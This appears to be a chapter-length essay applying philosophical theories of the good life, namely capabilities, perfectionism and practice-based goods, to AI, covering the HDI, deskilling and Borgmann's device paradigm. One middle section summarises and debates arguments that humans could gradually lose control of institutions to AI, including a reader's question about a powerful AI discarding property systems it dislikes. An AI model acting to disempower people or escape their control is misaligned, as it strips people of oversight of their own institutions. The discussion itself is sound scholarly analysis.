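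Because conversion factors vary so much, equal resources can leave people very unequal. A man who uses a wheelchair may have the same income as his brother but no way of getting to work. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* describes this as half of Sen's critique of earlier views. The other half is directed at utilitarians, who judge a society by the total well-being of its members.

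Sen counts opportunities as well as functionings because of the difference between fasting and starving. A rich man on a religious fast and a poor man in a famine may eat equally little and be equally undernourished. Anyone who looked only at their nutrition would find no difference between them, but the rich man can eat whenever he decides to. Sen concludes that a government should make sure people are able to eat and should not force food on those who choose to fast. (Young children are an exception. Few people think a five-year-old should be free to stay illiterate.)

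### Why contentment can mislead

An *adaptive preference* is a preference that has changed to fit what is available. Sen thinks people in lasting poverty or subjection often learn to want little, because it hurts to keep wanting what they will never get. If we judge their lives by satisfaction, we may conclude that they are doing fine and that those who deprived them did little harm.

Sen gives an example in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, researchers surveyed people near Calcutta about their health. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5 per cent of the widows did. Widows were among the most deprived people in Bengal, and Sen doubts that they were so much healthier than the widowers. He thinks they had come to regard poor health as normal.

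This argument has limits, because everybody adapts, often wisely. A climber who loses the use of his legs and takes up painting may come to love it, and it would be insulting to tell him that his new preference doesn't count. Outsiders can also mistake an unfamiliar way of life for a deprived one. Sen's example shows that contentment is weak evidence that a life is going well, but it doesn't justify overruling contented people. The same difficulty arises when an AI product, rather than poverty, shapes what people want.

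### Nussbaum's list

Sen never said exactly which capabilities matter. Martha Nussbaum, an American philosopher who worked with him in the 1980s, thinks that a theory of justice has to. In *Creating Capabilities* (2011), she lists ten:

1. Life: living to a normal length.
2. Bodily health, including adequate food and shelter.
3. Bodily integrity: safety from assault, and choice in sex and reproduction.
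4. Senses, imagination and thought, developed by education.
5. Emotions: being able to love, grieve and feel justified anger.
6. Practical reason: forming an idea of the good and planning one's life by it.
7. Affiliation: living with others, on terms of self-respect and equal dignity.
8. Other species: living with concern for animals, plants and nature.
9. Play.
10. Control over one's environment, both political (taking part in government) and material (holding property and seeking work).

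Nussbaum holds that a just society must bring every citizen up to a threshold in all ten capabilities on her list, and that an abundance of one cannot make up for the lack of another. She thinks Sen's general talk of freedom is too permissive because some freedoms, such as the freedom of the rich to buy elections, are bad. Sen replies that he accepts lists made for a particular purpose but objects to a philosopher fixing one list for everybody, because he thinks the people affected should decide by public discussion what belongs on it and how much each item counts.

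In *Capabilitarianism*, Ingrid Robeyns criticises Nussbaum's account of the capability approach and treats the approach as a general framework that different theories can fill in. That seems right, since a constitution may need a fixed list of entitlements, while a study of deaf people in one city may need a quite different list. But Nussbaum has a good reply to Sen's reliance on public discussion, because the fairness of a discussion depends on people's ability to take part in it. A society has to secure at least education and political control for its people before anyone can trust what it decides about the rest of the list.

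### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published a rough measure based on these ideas since 1990. The Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq wanted a single number that could compete with national income for politicians' attention. Sen thought one number was too crude, but helped him create it.

The *Human Development Index* (HDI) combines three indices that normally run from 0 to 1. For health, a life expectancy of 20 years scores 0 and one of 85 scores 1. The education index averages the schooling that adults have had and the schooling that children can expect. The income index uses a logarithm, like the relation between income and satisfaction, so each doubling of income per person adds about 0.105 until the index reaches its cap at $75,000. The HDI is the geometric mean of the three:

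HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

Suppose one country scores 0.9 for health, 0.8 for education and 0.7 for income. Its HDI is the cube root of 0.504, or about 0.796. A second country scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, which gives the cube root of 0.486, or about 0.786. Both countries have a simple average of 0.8, which would put them in UNDP's "very high" category. The geometric mean penalises uneven development, so it puts both just below that category and ranks the second country lower.

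The index doesn't cover political freedom, so a dictatorship with a literate population can score well. It also omits personal safety, leisure and the state of the environment, and as a national average it hides inequality. UNDP publishes separate indices for inequality, gender and poverty. The index measures functionings (years lived and years of schooling) and a resource (income) rather than capabilities themselves.

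UNDP's last two reports describe a slowdown. The 2025 report projected the smallest rise in the HDI since 1990, apart from the pandemic years. UN News' *‘Alarming’ slowdown in human development* (2025) reports that the gap between rich and poor countries had also widened for the fourth year in a row. According to Down To Earth's *Global human development progress hits 35-year low* (2026), the next report found that the global index rose by only 0.001 in 2025, a fifth of its average yearly rise between 1999 and 2019. At that pace, the world would reach the "very high" category around 2060 instead of 2030. The number of people in multidimensional poverty, which covers several kinds of deprivation, rose for the first time since UNDP began counting in 2010.

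Meanwhile, the world economy kept growing at about 2.3 per cent a year. This is some evidence against the view that growth brings the other goods with it, though a few years of war, food shortages and recovery from a pandemic are a poor test of what growth does over a century.

The 2026 report is mainly about people's relationship with nature, and it introduces an index of how well countries make nature accessible, respect it and protect it. WAM's *Global human development progress slows to lowest level since COVID-19* (2026) gives average scores of 0.62 for the least developed countries and 0.61 for the most developed, with countries in between scoring lowest. Concern for nature is on Nussbaum's list, and countries evidently don't acquire it just by becoming richer.

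### What AI could open and close

UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* (2025) is about AI and choice. UNDP argues that what matters is the choices people have and can act on, and criticizes discussions of what AI can do for treating technology as if it existed in isolation. It wants economies in which people work with AI instead of competing against it. In a survey for the report, about half of respondents thought that AI could automate their jobs, yet six in ten expected it to improve their working lives.

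For a capability theorist, AI most obviously does good when it makes up for a missing conversion factor. In *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (2024), Nicholas Card and colleagues describe a 45-year-old man whose motor neurone disease had made his speech almost unintelligible. They implanted electrodes in his brain and trained software to work out which words he was trying to say. The software got about 97 per cent of them right, and a computer read them aloud in a voice like his own before the disease. He could talk to his family again, though he was only one patient and the treatment requires brain surgery.

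AI can also help people who have no expert to turn to. Robert Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied nearly 40,000 visits to clinics in Nairobi run by Penda Health, which carried out the research with OpenAI. Clinicians who had an AI system check their notes made 16 per cent fewer errors in diagnosis and 13 per cent fewer in treatment than those who did not. Patients did not report significantly better recoveries, so the evidence for better care is stronger than the evidence for better health. The system also needed clinics, electricity and trained staff. An AI system, like a bicycle, is a resource that does little for people who lack the conditions for using it.

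AI can also take opportunities away. Suppose a council replaces its benefits office with an AI system. One claimant is delighted to apply at midnight in her own language. Another would rather explain her case to a person but no longer can. Both fill in the same form, and both may get their money. The difference between them is like the one between fasting and starving, because only the first would have chosen to apply this way. If the staff who knew the rules have left and claimants have forgotten how to manage without the system, the council may find it hard to bring the old office back.

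### Gradual disempowerment

Whole societies could lose alternatives in this way. Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their institutions without any AI system rebelling against them. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without people's work and participation.
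2. AI systems will become able to replace people in most of these roles.
3. Companies and governments compete, so those that keep relying on people will tend to lose to those that don't.
4. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them, and people's votes and purchases lose force too.
5. Losses in one area deepen losses in the others, since economic power shapes politics and culture, and they in turn shape the economy.

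They conclude that people could permanently lose their influence over the institutions they live under. For example, a state that lives on taxes from AI companies has little incentive to represent citizens whose work it doesn't need. People might still enjoy excellent medicine and plentiful entertainment, but they would have lost the political half of the last capability on Nussbaum's list, and they might eventually lose the rest if the institutions stopped providing for them.

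The first premise may exaggerate how much people's welfare depends on their usefulness. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work. But pensioners vote, and so do workers, who have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Nobody has seen how a state treats its citizens when it needs hardly any of them.

In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), Tyler Cowen asks when humans were ever in control. He points out that any individual would be helpless against a society that united against them, but that this rarely happens because people don't collude. He sees no reason why AI systems in China and America would collude either, and he expects cheap, widely copied AI to preserve checks and balances. This would be a strong reply to a theory that depended on collusion, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires only that each employer and government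 decide separately that it can do without people. Their third premise relies on the same competition that Cowen expects to protect people.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that even if wages disappeared, some people would still own capital, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. If AI systems reliably did what people wanted, the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful advisers to warn them if they were losing control, and they could agree to stop. The paper offers a guess that a world in which such systems still leave everyone powerless is ten times less likely than one in which a few people hold extreme power. But this concedes most of what a capability theorist fears, because nearly everyone loses control if only a few owners keep it. Ownership also depends on a state that enforces property rights, and one reader responding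 to *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* asks why a very powerful AI would keep such a system if it disliked the results.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper by legal scholars, answers more briefly that humans will still be able to vote, regulate AI and redistribute income to those who lose their jobs. Capability theorists distinguish a formal right from a real freedom. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people may keep their formal rights but worry that these will have less and less effect.

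Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks they have left out people's resistance. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that their account includes only feedback that makes matters worse, as though a society would slide towards catastrophe without noticing or objecting. He expects political movements and serious conflict, perhaps set off merely by the anticipation of advanced AI. History supports this expectation, but strikes have been among the most effective tactics of popular movements, and a strike works only while somebody needs the strikers. Resistance is therefore more likely to succeed early, while people's labour is still needed. This also weakens the critic's suggestion that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, since people may notice the problem only after losing some of their means of responding.

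Handing decisions to machines need not be a loss if people can still take them back. The critic thinks that well-designed AI might govern better than selfish and short-sighted humans do, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes how humanity could keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. For example, a patient under anaesthetic controls nothing, but she chose the operation and can refuse the next one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes dependence and temporary delegation from permanent disempowerment, in which people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it.

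### Vague rankings and unwanted options

Many economists object that the capability approach is too vague to rank outcomes. If AI brings longer lives but less political control, for example, we seem unable to use the approach to judge whether things have improved. Sen accepts that some comparisons have no answer but denies that this makes the approach useless. We can judge a famine worse than a good harvest without exact weights. Similarly, if one policy is better than another under every weighting of capabilities that people find reasonable, we can prefer it without agreeing on the weights.

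The Human Development Index (HDI) ranks countries precisely, but the economist Martin Ravallion objected in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012) that its formula values a year of life far less in poor countries than in rich ones. In a country with a life expectancy of 60 and an income of $1,000 per person, about $61 more income per person makes up for the loss of a year of life expectancy in the HDI score. In a country with a life expectancy of 80 and an income of $50,000 per person, it takes about $5,550. Hardly anyone would defend these valuations if asked about them directly.

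Still, the vagueness matters for AI. Under Nussbaum's thresholds, a society that cures cancer but leaves its citizens without a political voice is clearly unjust, though many cancer patients might disagree. Sen would leave the matter to public discussion, which is difficult if AI is weakening the institutions where that discussion takes place.

Another objection is that having more options can make people worse off. Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (2000) offered shoppers a tasting display of either 6 jams or 24. About 30 per cent of those who stopped at the small display bought a jar, compared with 3 per cent at the large one. But when Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 50 experiments in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (2010), the average effect was close to zero, although too much choice did put people off in some of them.

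Sen can also answer that capabilities are opportunities people have reason to value, and an eighteenth kind of jam hardly qualifies. An option is harder to dismiss when it leaves people who refuse it worse off than before. If most parents at a school buy their children an AI tutor for the evenings, a family that would rather let its daughter play outside can still do so, but she may now fall behind her classmates. A capability theorist has to count both the new opportunity the tutor gives the family and the disadvantage it adds to the old one.

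## The good life as the use of human abilities

Capability theorists want people to have real opportunities and mostly let each person decide whether to use them. Perfectionists think opportunities are not enough, because living well means using one's abilities and using them well. If a man could have read, travelled and made friends, but spent forty years in front of the television, they would say his life went badly. Perfectionists therefore have a special reason to worry about machines that do things for people.

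### Aristotle's function argument

Aristotle set out to say what *eudaimonia* is. Translators usually render the word as "happiness", but it means living well rather than feeling good. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he looks for it in the *ergon*, or function, of a human being. His argument, which Boise State University's *The Function Argument (Ethics I.7)* (2021) breaks into numbered premises, goes roughly like this:

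1. If a thing has a function, its good lies in performing that function well.
2. Craftsmen have functions, and so do the organs of the body. It would be absurd if human beings had none.
3. The human function must be something peculiar to humans. Plants also feed and grow, and animals also perceive, so what remains is the active life of the part of the soul that reasons.
4. Doing anything well means doing it with the virtue, or excellence, that suits it.
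5. So the human good is rational activity in accordance with virtue, over a complete life.

An obvious objection to the second premise is that a tanner has a function because other people want leather, but human beings were not made to meet anyone's need. Lacewing, in *Aristotle's function argument*, answers that *ergon* is better understood as a thing's characteristic activity than as its purpose. That removes the need for a designer, but it makes the first premise harder to believe, since a good eye sees well without benefiting from it. In 1957 the philosopher Peter Glassen accused Aristotle of confusing what makes someone a good human being with what is good for that person, and this is probably the argument's weakest step. A soldier who dies at twenty holding a bridge may be an admirable human being without having had a life that went well for him.

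Aristotle could reply that people, unlike eyes, do have a good, and that it must have something to do with the kind of creature they are. That seems right, but it doesn't show that excellence is the whole of that good. Lee argues in *The Function Argument in the Eudemian Ethics* that Aristotle's other main treatise on ethics reaches its conclusion without mentioning the human function, and so avoids a fallacy that critics find in the better-known version of the argument.

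Even if the argument succeeds, it establishes rather little, since a swindler can also reason skilfully. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics*, critics often complain that the argument is too general to show that justice or courage benefits anyone. Aristotle called his definition an outline, and he was addressing people whose upbringing had already taught them to enjoy acting justly.

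If machines can reason, Aristotle's third premise has a problem. In the passage quoted in Philosophy Level's *Aristotle's Function Argument*, he sets perception aside because horses and cattle have it too, and the same test would set reason aside. His view of the human *ergon* holds up better. Baker (2015), in *The Concept of Ergon*, points out that for Aristotle the *ergon* of a sculptor is a sculpture, whereas the *ergon* of a human being is an activity, namely living in a certain way. A machine might therefore make a sculpture in a sculptor's place, but it could not live her life for her.

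### Hurka's perfectionism

Thomas Hurka, a Canadian philosopher, rebuilt the theory in *Perfectionism* (1993). He gave up the idea that the abilities that matter must be unique to humans, since humans are also the only animals that light fires and damage the climate. He looked instead for properties that people could not lack and still be human. Some of these are trivial, such as taking up space, so he counted only those that people have as living things. That leaves a human body, theoretical reason, which forms beliefs, and practical reason, which forms intentions and carries them out. In his theory, these abilities matter whether or not machines can also reason, and developing them gives a person health and strength, knowledge, and achievement.

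Hurka also distinguishes important knowledge from trivia, valuing a belief more highly the more of a person's other beliefs it explains. An understanding of gravity explains tides, planets and falling cups, but knowing the number of blades of grass on a lawn explains nothing else. He treats aims in a similar way, so founding a school ranks highly because it organises thousands of small tasks under one purpose spanning years and involving many people. Pleasure has no value of its own in this theory, which many readers find hard to accept. Hurka presented the theory as an account of what makes a human life good rather than of what is good *for* a person. That sidesteps Glassen's objection, but a perfectionist about well-being still has to answer it.

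Someone with limited time has to choose between going deep into one thing and doing several. Suppose we could give people marks for their knowledge and achievement in each of two fields. A specialist scores 9 and 1, while a generalist scores 4 and 4, a lower total because beginners in any field have to work hard for a long time before they achieve much. If we take the ordinary average, the specialist wins by 5 to 4. If we multiply the marks and take the square root, much as the Human Development Index does with its three parts, the generalist wins by 4 to 3. But by the second method a genius with 25 and 1 scores 5 and beats them both. The marks are only an illustration, since nobody can measure lives this exactly, but they show how Hurka can favour a rounded life for most people without concluding that Mozart should have specialised less.

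### Ferdman on tools that discourage effort

Avigail Ferdman, a philosopher at the Technion in Haifa, applied this kind of perfectionism to digital technology in the journal *Philosophy & Technology* in 2024. Her list of abilities is longer than Hurka's and includes knowing, creating, forming relationships, acting morally and using the body, as well as willpower, which people need to develop the others. She combines the list with the idea of an *affordance*, an action that someone's surroundings make possible and often encourage. For example, a library encourages reading, and a staircase encourages climbing, though less so if there is a lift beside it. People tend not to do things that their surroundings don't encourage, so how far they develop their abilities depends on where they live as well as on their character.

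Ferdman (2024), in *The Goodness of Technology and Digital Affordances*, uses the example of a navigation app. A driver who finds her own way has to notice landmarks and fit them into a mental map. With the app, she only follows directions. She arrives less flustered and is happy with the arrangement. A hedonist sees a gain, and so does a desire theorist if all the driver wanted was to get there. Ferdman thinks the driver may be worse off, because she has stopped using an ability and may lose it. The loss doesn't hurt, so neither the driver nor anyone else is likely to notice it.

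Ferdman (2025), in *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, worries less about the loss of particular skills than about the decline of the general capacities underneath them. She accepts that basket-weaving and even coding could die out harmlessly, and that the washing machine freed people from drudgery. She is especially concerned that AI could take over so many everyday activities at once that people have few places left to practise these capacities. She calls such surroundings "capacity-hostile environments". Her main example is the AI assistant that helps run its user's life. One scheduling app already lays out the day's tasks each morning, moves them when something overruns, tells the user when to take a break and prompts her to write a journal entry in the evening. Ferdman argues that such a user learns to follow plans rather than make them, and learns less from a failed plan because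 she can blame the assistant. Unlike a good mentor, the assistant also does not step back once the user can manage alone.

Company directors have long had secretaries who did all of this, and they don't seem to have forgotten how to plan. Ferdman could say that the directors spent the time saved on harder decisions, and she accepts that an AI user who did the same would lose nothing. But then her conclusion depends on what most people do with the effort they save, and her evidence that they will not use it well is thin. She calls some of it tentative, and part of it comes from journalists and bloggers.

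Wittingslow (2024), in *Building Perfectionist Ethics into Action-theoretic Accounts of Function*, objected that older tools also encourage some abilities and discourage others, so there is no reason in principle to single out digital ones. Ferdman largely agreed. Her reply was that digital technology spreads much faster, and that companies often design it to be effortless or addictive, which weakens the willpower people would need to resist it. For the same reason she thinks it is useless to tell people to try harder, since only "virtuous superheroes" would manage it. She would rather have designers build assistants that limit their own use, suggest things the user would not have thought of and send her back to other people. (Whether a company should decide what is good for its users is another matter.)

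### Vallor on moral skill

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, focuses mainly on moral abilities. In *Technology and the Virtues* (2016), she argues that technology now changes too unpredictably for anyone to write the right rules in advance, so people need the character to cope with surprises. She describes twelve "technomoral virtues", including honesty, self-control, humility, courage, empathy and care. Most are old virtues that she draws from Aristotelian, Confucian and Buddhist ethics and adapts to new conditions. For example, people now need self-control to resist products that engineers have tested on millions of users.

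People develop virtues through practice. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), Vallor argues that people become good at moral judgement by making many judgements, and that machines can remove the occasions for making them. Suppose a daughter hands the night-time care of her father to a robot. She may love him as much as ever, but she loses a chance to practise patience. Vallor doesn't think the loss is inevitable. If the robot lets the daughter sleep, she may be kinder to her father the next day.

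Children who grow up with such machines may never acquire the skill. Charles Ess, who also writes on digital ethics, compares these children to the citizens of *Brave New World*, who don't mind being unfree because they have forgotten, or never learned, what freedom was for. Those citizens resemble Sen's widows, whose contentment showed very little about how well they were doing.

In *The AI Mirror* (2024), Vallor compares AI systems to mirrors. Developers train them on records of what people have said and done, and the systems reproduce the patterns in those records. She fears that people will mistake the reflection for a mind, perhaps one better than their own, and stop trusting themselves to decide how to live. Because the records come from the past, relying on these systems would also make it harder for people to change.

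Vallor (2024) argues in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* that calling AI "superhuman" makes this mistake easier. She recalls asking Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, how a machine without empathy, moral intelligence or conscious self-reflection could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. She agreed with him that powerful AI is dangerous and needs much better regulation, but she objected to what the word implies. If a machine surpasses humans by completing tasks more efficiently, then being human must consist in completing tasks, which most people don't do very efficiently. OpenAI's charter is open to the same objection because it defines artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work".

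Calling AI "superhuman" can diminish people in a way that calling a crane's strength superhuman does not, because many people, including Aristotle, have thought that intelligence is what makes us human, and few have thought that about lifting things. Vallor's argument doesn't really depend on her claim that AI systems have no experiences at all, which some philosophers would dispute, or on machines staying bad at anything. Even if a machine outperformed people at every task in an office, it would still be a mistake to think that the people were there only to perform tasks.

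### The perfectionist case for AI

Perfectionists don't have to dislike machines. Aristotle thought a good life requires leisure, which in his Athens depended on the labour of slaves. In the *Politics* he remarked that if shuttles could weave by themselves, masters would have no need of slaves. Much of what people do all day exercises few of the abilities on Hurka's or Ferdman's list. A nurse who spends two hours of her shift copying figures between forms is not developing her practical reason, and she would develop it more by talking to her patients. It is also not obvious that people should mourn the skills they give up. Rao's *‘Deskilling’* quotes The Atlantic's advice to workers to "resist the tug of sentimentality" about hard-won abilities that have become obsolete.

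AI could also help people use their abilities more. Ferdman says that becoming skilled normally takes a mentor, and most people have never had a good one for most of the things they might have liked to learn. A retired bus driver who wants to understand relativity can now ask an AI tutor the same basic question as many times as they need. A novelist can ask for the three weakest pages of a draft and then rewrite them herself, which is the kind of hard work perfectionists admire. Hurka's problem of depth and balance also becomes easier, because one drawback of a rounded life is the long time spent as a beginner, which an AI tutor shortens.

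In all these cases the person still does the difficult part. But the same system will do that part too if she asks, and at the end of a long day she may well ask. The way people use the free time they already have is not very encouraging either. According to official time-use surveys, Americans spend about half of their leisure watching television. A perfectionist might reply that tired people watch television, and that people with less drudgery in their lives would be less tired, but nobody yet knows how far that is true.

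### Objections to the theory itself

Human nature may not be a guide to how anyone should live. People evolved curiosity and friendship, but also jealousy and a talent for deceit, all because these traits helped our ancestors to reproduce. Many biologists would add that species have no essences of the kind Hurka needs. Philippa Foot defended natural standards in *Natural Goodness* (2001) by comparing humans with other living things. She thought that a person without justice is defective in much the same way as a wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't hunt with it. But a wolf that never breeds seems defective too, and hardly anyone would say that of a childless scholar. It is safer to hold that using human abilities is good without basing that claim on human nature. Hurka did something like this in *The Best Things in Life* (2011), which defends knowledge and achievement as goods. But perfectionism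 then looks much like an objective list theory, and no longer explains why the things on the list belong there.

Others object that the theory ranks disabled or ordinary lives too low. Its history adds to the worry, since Aristotle thought that only free men could become fully virtuous. Perfectionists can reply that most disabilities do not stop anyone from thinking, loving or making things, and Ferdman's emphasis on surroundings helps to explain why a missing ramp may limit a life more than a wheelchair does. Ordinary lives also use these abilities more than critics suppose, because bringing up three children on a small income takes a great deal of practical reason. Severe intellectual disability is harder for the theory to accommodate. The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay has written about her daughter Sesha, who cannot speak but delights in music and in the people she loves. On a list like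 Ferdman's, which includes relationships, Sesha's life contains something very important, but the theory will still rank it below most others.

Some perfectionists would avoid this by judging each person against her own potential. But that wrongly implies that a brain injury at birth does not harm a child so long as she fulfils what potential remains. It is better to admit that some lives contain less of certain goods, and to insist that this does not affect how much the people living them matter.

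The *situationist* objection comes from psychology. In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students across a campus to give a short talk, and arranged for a man to slump in a doorway on their route. Of the students with time to spare, 63 per cent offered help, compared with only 10 per cent of those who thought they were late. The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris concluded from experiments like this that people's behaviour depends much less on stable character than Aristotle's followers assume. If so, it makes little sense to build an account of the good life on virtues that hardly anyone has.

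Aristotle's defenders reply that he never thought virtue was common, and that a single afternoon is a poor test of character. The experiment also had only forty students. People's behaviour is much more consistent when psychologists average it over many occasions. Tollon (2024), in *Technology and the Situationist Challenge to Virtue Ethics*, goes further and builds the finding into the theory, arguing that if people are so sensitive to their surroundings, often without knowing it, an account of living well has to include those surroundings. Designers can then use what psychologists learn to help people flourish. This reply fits Ferdman's view better than Vallor's. Ferdman already expects surroundings to largely determine how well people live, whereas situationism gives Vallor reason to doubt that cultivating twelve virtues would protect people for long.

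Finally, people may change so much that different things become good for them. Plato's Socrates worried that writing would ruin people's memories. He was probably right that few readers would learn to recite the *Iliad*, but we don't pity people for being able to read. Perhaps our descendants will be just as untroubled by losing the ability to plan their own week. Ferdman can answer that writing replaced one way of knowing things with others and left the capacity to know intact, so the comparison holds only if AI does the same. This is a good reply about people who remain recognisably like us, but it is weaker for descendants with altered brains who have no use for friendship or for finding things out. A perfectionist could say that such beings might flourish in their own way, as dolphins do. But this would not show that humanity had progressed by turning into them, just as a woman would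 not make progress by turning into a flourishing dolphin.

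## Goods that depend on practices, relationships and limits

Perfectionists think the good life depends on what a person does with her abilities, much of which she could do alone. Other philosophers and religious thinkers hold that many goods exist only in things people share, such as a craft, a meal or a marriage, and that these goods require people to accept some limits. They fear that technology can destroy such a good while appearing to supply more of it. Suppose a village has a mediocre choir. Streaming gives every villager better singing at any hour, and attendance falls until the choir closes. The villagers can now hear more music than before, but the choir's members no longer sing together.

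### Heidegger and Ellul

The German philosopher Martin Heidegger thought that modern technology is a way of seeing the world as well as a collection of machines. In *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954), he argues that this way of seeing presents everything as *Bestand*, or "standing-reserve", meaning stock available to be ordered. His main example is a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine. An old wooden bridge leaves the river as it was, but the plant turns it into a supplier of water pressure. Heidegger argues that even as part of a landscape people love, the Rhine is something the holiday industry has ordered for tour groups.

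People can come to see each other as resources too, and Heidegger found this view in talk of "human resources" and of a clinic's supply of patients. A company that collects novels and family photographs as training data for AI has a similar outlook. Heidegger would object to this whether or not it harmed the novelists, because he thought that someone who sees a novel only as text to process no longer sees what it is. He doubted that people could fix this by managing technology better, because wanting to manage everything is part of the outlook. He placed a rather vague hope in art.

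Many people recognise the outlook he describes, but he gives little reason to think it drives out all others. An engineer who spends the week calculating water pressure can still swim in the Rhine on Sunday.

Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and Protestant lay theologian, argued that efficiency becomes an end in itself. In *The Technological Society* (1954), he uses the word "technique" for any method rationally designed to be as efficient as possible, which includes advertising and army drill as well as machines. Once one method measurably beats the others, a firm or an army that keeps a slower one tends to lose, so nobody really chooses the faster one. Its side effects then require further techniques. People first wanted efficiency for the sake of something else, but in time they judge every activity by it.

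A teacher might adopt an AI marking tool so that she can spend more time with her pupils. Her school notices how quickly she marks and gives her a larger class. She ends up with less time for each pupil, even though nobody thinks marking matters more than pupils. Ellul's argument relies on competition in much the same way as the later argument that people could gradually lose control of their institutions. His argument is too sweeping as a law, because towns close their centres to cars and countries have banned human cloning. But Ellul said he was describing what would happen if people failed to resist.

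### MacIntyre's goods internal to a practice

The Scottish philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre explained more exactly what efficiency might leave out. *After Virtue* (1981) defines a *practice* as a complex cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence, such as chess, farming or physics. By trying to meet those standards, people achieve goods that they could not get in any other way, which MacIntyre calls *internal* to the practice. Money, fame and power are *external* goods, because there are always other ways to get them.

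He imagines teaching chess to a clever child who would rather have sweets. The adult gives the child sweets for playing, and more for winning. As long as the child wants only the sweets, the child has every reason to cheat if they can get away with it. In time, the child may start to care about the analysis and competition that chess offers. A child who cheats then defeats only themselves, since nobody can get the satisfaction of seeing a combination by having someone else see it.

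External goods also belong to somebody, so one person's gain is often another's loss, whereas a new way of painting enriches everyone who paints. But practices need institutions to pay for them, and institutions compete for external goods. A physics department has to win grants, and one that counts published papers may reward people who produce papers without doing much physics. AI makes this easier. (The way such counts can take over people's own reasoning is what C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture.)

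A practice can survive even when machines excel at it. Computers have played chess better than any human since around the turn of the century, but people still play it because nobody relied on chess players to produce games. Translation and illustration are in more danger because customers pay for the product, and if a machine makes it more cheaply, these practices may lose the income that kept them going.

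In medicine, patients' interests matter more than doctors'. A patient wants the right diagnosis and does not much care whether her doctor found it rewarding to make. MacIntyre can accept this, because he counts the excellence of the product among a practice's internal goods, along with the kind of life its members lead. But he can add that somebody has to be able to tell good work from bad, and people learn to do that by taking part in the practice. If machines take over diagnosis from doctors, patients may have to rely on whatever measure of success the machines' owners provide.

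### Borgmann's hearth

Albert Borgmann, a German-born philosopher who taught in Montana, applied ideas like these to ordinary household objects. In *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life* (1984), he compares a hearth with central heating. A hearth warms a house, but it also does several other things:

- It gathers the household, because the other rooms are cold. (*Focus* is the Latin word for hearth.)
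- It gives people tasks. In Borgmann's picture the father cuts the wood, the mother builds the fire and the children keep the firebox full.
- It requires skills, which parents teach their children.
- It keeps people in touch with the day and the season, since the house is cold until somebody lights the fire.

Central heating supplies warmth but none of the hearth's other goods. Borgmann calls the hearth a *thing* and the heating system a *device*. A device separates its *commodity* (what people want from it) from the *machinery* that produces it. It makes the commodity available, by which he means instant, present everywhere, safe and easy. The hearth meets none of these conditions, because it takes time to light, heats one room, can burn the house down and goes out if nobody knows how to tend it.

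One way to tell a device from a thing is to ask whether replacing the machinery would change what people do. If an engineer swapped a family's gas boiler for a heat pump while they were on holiday, they might never notice, as long as the house stayed at 20 degrees. Replacing a hearth would change how the family spends its evenings. Borgmann thought that modern societies replace things with devices in nearly every part of life, a pattern he called the *device paradigm*. For example, a frozen dinner replaces cooking, and a recording replaces playing music.

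The AI system that writes Anna's letters to Ruth is a device in this sense. It produces a warm letter immediately and without effort, and its makers could install a different model without Anna noticing. AI companions provide conversation in the same way. The perfectionist's complaint is about the loss to Anna's abilities. Borgmann adds that the loss extends to the correspondence itself, which has changed for Ruth too, even though she has never used the system.

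He wanted people to protect what he called *focal practices*, such as cooking and eating together or long-distance running, and to use devices to support these practices rather than give devices up. A runner can wear modern shoes, and a family that eats together can own a dishwasher. He admitted that he could not prove which practices deserve this protection. He thought people could only point to them and speak up for them, which will persuade those who have enjoyed a long dinner more readily than those who have not.

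### *Magnifica Humanitas* and the Catholic view

The most influential statement of this kind in 2026 was the Catholic Church's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, on "safeguarding the human person in the ...". Leo signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII defended workers' right to a living wage and to form unions during the Industrial Revolution. Leo XIV had told the cardinals in 2025 that he chose his name partly because AI was bringing a comparable upheaval.

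Leo calls on governments to regulate the technology industry and warns that human dignity is "threatened by new forms of dehumanization", as vanden Heuvel (2026) reports in The Nation. He also speaks of "new forms of slavery", according to Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026). These warnings presuppose an account of the person that the Church had set out over several decades.

On that account, people have dignity because God made them in his image, and they have it whether or not they are clever or useful. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI that two Vatican departments published in January 2025, draws on this account to describe human intelligence as belonging to a whole person, who has a body, lives among others and seeks truth for its own sake. The note warns against inferring from AI's performance on tasks that it has this kind of intelligence, and says that nobody should present an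 AI system as a person. Vallor's objection to the word "superhuman" is similar, but she does not base it on belief in God.

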